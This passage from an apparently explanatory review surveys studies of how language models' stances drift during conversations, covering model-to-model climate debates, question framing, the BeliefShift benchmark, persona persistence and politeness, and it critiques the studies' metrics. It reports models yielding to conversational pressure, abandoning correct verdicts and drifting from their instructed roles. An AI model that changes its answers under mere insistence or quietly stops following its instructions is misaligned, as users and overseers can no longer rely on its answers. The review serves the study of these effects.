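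Style was more regular than stance. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each reply for traits such as flattery and rebuttal. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models did, and its partners began to do so too. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly found that, over 100 turns, models told to be cold or sarcastic drifted back towards their default style.

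Ko and Geiping measured stance by having models rate six statements from 1 to 5 after every turn. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own level, with Grok 4.1 on the supportive side and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side, some GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, and Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. A habit such as commenting on the conversation can spread in the same way whichever side a model argues, but a stance also depends on the assigned side, the model's own leaning on the topic and the partner's resistance, which can favour different stances. Grok's replies became similar to its partners' in wording and meaning while their stances remained different.

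A newer experiment shows how a forecast can succeed for each model individually but fail for the pair. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) reports 480 debates of 20 rounds about the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The *opponent* was told to argue for human causes, natural causes or neither, while the *discussant* had no assigned position. Both rated their views from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human activity).

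| Discussant and opponent | Discussant's shift | Opponent's shift | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna and Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 |
| Gemini and Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 |
| Luna and Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 |
| Gemini and Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 |

Predictions for the other rows based on only the first two would miss the shift by 0.07 points for Luna as opponent, 0.14 for Luna as discussant and 0.30 for Gemini as discussant, though by 0.86 for Gemini as opponent. But on average, the gap narrowed when a model debated itself, though clearly only for Luna, and widened in both mixed pairings. In the last row, the two models moved a total of 2.09 points from an average gap of 1.63, so in many pairs the models probably moved past each other.

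Most models had stopped changing their ratings by the end of the debate. The discussant gave the same rating after each of the last three rounds in 79.6 per cent of debates, and the opponent did so in 70.0 per cent. A late rating therefore predicted the final one well, even in debates where the two sides never agreed.

### New questions instead of arguments

A user can also shift a model's answers without arguing, by asking about different sides of an issue. In *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) held 1,180 conversations of 15 questions each on subjects such as vaccines, nutrition and data privacy. Before each answer, the system searched the web and added the top 20 pages to the context. GPT-4o labelled every answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

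The label can change at most 14 times over 15 questions. It changed 1.9 times on average for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4 for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.2 for GPT-4o mini. The averages hardly varied with *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, so random wording does not explain the changes.

The labels may explain many of the changes in stance. GPT-4o's instructions define "supportive" as agreeing with the question's premise, and between 30 and 40 per cent of the questions ask for counter-evidence, criticise methods or raise other difficulties. Suppose a model always holds that vaccines are effective but have rare side effects. It would agree with the premise of a question about either the benefits or the side effects, but might reject a premise that overstates them. Five questions that raise difficulties, scattered among ten ordinary ones, could produce up to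 ten changes of label without any change in the model's view.

A hand check of 500 labels found high agreement, but this shows only that GPT-4o followed the definitions. The overall "chameleon score" is even harder to interpret because it combines label changes with the judge's estimate of the model's confidence and how often the model reused sources. A model could therefore raise its score by citing the same good source twice.

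If the wording of the current question determines most of the labels, the final label should be easy to predict by asking the last question in a new conversation. Ratnakar and Raghavendra did not test this, and they kept the order of the questions fixed, so their results cannot separate the effect of the last question from that of the earlier ones. They tested only three models, all from 2025 or earlier.

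### Telling justified change from unjustified drift

None of these measurements shows whether a model was right to change. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tried to separate changes made in response to evidence from changes made under conversational pressure, which it calls "drift". Its benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user learns something new, in some the user contradicts an earlier statement, and in others the conversation could nudge the user's opinion without offering evidence.

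The benchmark tests whether a model can estimate what the *user* believes, using human annotators' answers as the correct ones. It doesn't measure the model's own stance, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether that stance would hold.

Myakala and colleagues report a trade-off between following evidence-driven changes in a user's beliefs and resisting drift. When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. But the formula for resisting drift has a flaw. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's real change, and subtracts the result from 1. If the user's belief stays the same, as it should in these sessions, the score is 1 however far the model's estimate moves. The score drops only if the annotators recorded a small change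 and the model's estimate moved the same way. A model that follows users closely could therefore lose points for correctly tracking a small change, which might produce the trade-off by itself.

Another, more useful measure in the benchmark is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the model changed its estimate, minus the share of pressure sessions in which it did so. A model that changes its estimate in 80 per cent of evidence sessions and 17 per cent of pressure sessions scores 0.63, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with retrieval. GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small model Llama 3 8B scored 0.19. The measure doesn't check whether the estimate moved in the right direction. Researchers could still apply the same subtraction to a model's own stance, comparing how often it changes after a sound argument with how often it changes after mere insistence. All seven models in the benchmark date from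 2024.

Questions with known answers offer a more direct test. In *Jagged Judges*, models that changed their verdicts under pressure moved away from the correct answer far more often than towards it. Much of this follows from the design, because the pressure always opposed the model's first verdict. If most first verdicts are right, even random changes will introduce more errors than they correct. The result shows that such pressure lowers accuracy overall, but not that false arguments persuade these models more easily than true ones.

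A change of stance can also be reasonable and still lead to a wrong answer. A judge model that is told that three independent reviewers disagree has some reason to reconsider, and it has no information showing that the researchers invented the reviewers. A benchmark with correct labels measures whether the model moved towards the truth, but not whether it responded sensibly to what it was told.

The climate debates include both good and bad changes of stance. Scientists have established that human activity is the main cause of climate change. Luna, as the opponent, moved towards that view, often against its instructions. Gemini, as the discussant, moved away from it even though it had no assigned position, and that change is hard to defend as a response to good arguments.

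Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5's stance on safety requests shifted in conversation with Claude Sonnet 4. Some of these shifts may have been improvements, because Claude Sonnet 4 often refused such requests and may have convinced GPT-5 that they were harmful. The shifts after reading are harder to justify. Books such as *The Conservative Mind* are well known, so their arguments were probably in the models' training data, and an ideal reasoner should not change its stance much on reading them again.

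### Role-play and politeness

When a model is instructed to take a stance, a later change may only mean that it has stopped following the instruction. This problem affects *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Most of the study's 266 participants debated a controversial topic with GPT-4o, which was told to take the opposite side. On a five-point scale, the model's stance moved by 1.19 points on average, or 1.48 when it had personal information about the user, mostly towards neutral. The people it debated moved by 0.87 and 0.93 points respectively, hardly more than the 0.75 points in a control group that only read a statement.

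Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate its own stance only after the conversation, and took its starting stance from the instructions. Part of the 1.19 points may therefore be a difference between the position they assigned and the rating GPT-4o would have given at the start. The rest may be the model following its instructions less closely as the debate went on, which is worth predicting but is not a change of mind.

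Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues tested whether such roles wear off over time. For each of five models, they gave ten copies strongly committed personas, five on each side of the subsidy question. Every copy stayed on its side for 20 rounds when there was no discussion, but with discussion the result depended on the model.

| Model | Copies still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|
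| GPT-4.1 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% |

Half of the Claude Opus 5 copies that left their side switched to the other side, and the rest presumably ended exactly in the middle. The passage of time does not explain these changes, since the control lasted just as long. The experiment cannot show whether the other copies' arguments persuaded these copies or only drew them out of character.

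If a model is dropping a role, its stance without the role should predict its final stance well. Of the two models in the climate debates, this holds for Luna but not for Gemini. Luna's average rating was 5.91 with no assigned position. When two copies of Luna debated, the partners hardly moved from that level, and the opponents ended on average only 0.21 points from them. Gemini's rating without a role was 4.72, but Gemini opponents moved by only 0.07 points on average against another Gemini, and against Luna they moved further towards natural causes.

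Politeness is easier to separate from stance, because a model can accept an argument in conversation and still report the same view. At each turn, Siahkamari and colleagues had the models accept, reject or ignore their partner's argument, and they collected the ratings in separate calls. In debates between two copies of Luna, the discussant accepted the argument 98.0 per cent of the time, but its average rating moved only 0.11 points. They also kept a running score that moved one point towards the partner after every acceptance and one point away after every rejection. Across all the debates, this score matched the separate rating only about a third of the time, so predictions of ratings based on agreeable replies would often be wrong.

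Some evidence suggests that the changes are more than politeness. Ko and Geiping asked models both for their own stance on a statement and for how correct the statement was, and the results were very similar. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, the models' actions changed as well as their words. But the models still had the conversation in their context in all these tests, so the same tendency to agree could have affected every result.

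This kind of change disappears once the text that caused it is gone, but within a conversation it might last for hundreds of turns or end as soon as the user changes the subject. Geng and colleagues measured it only immediately after each task and left the question of how long it lasts to future work.
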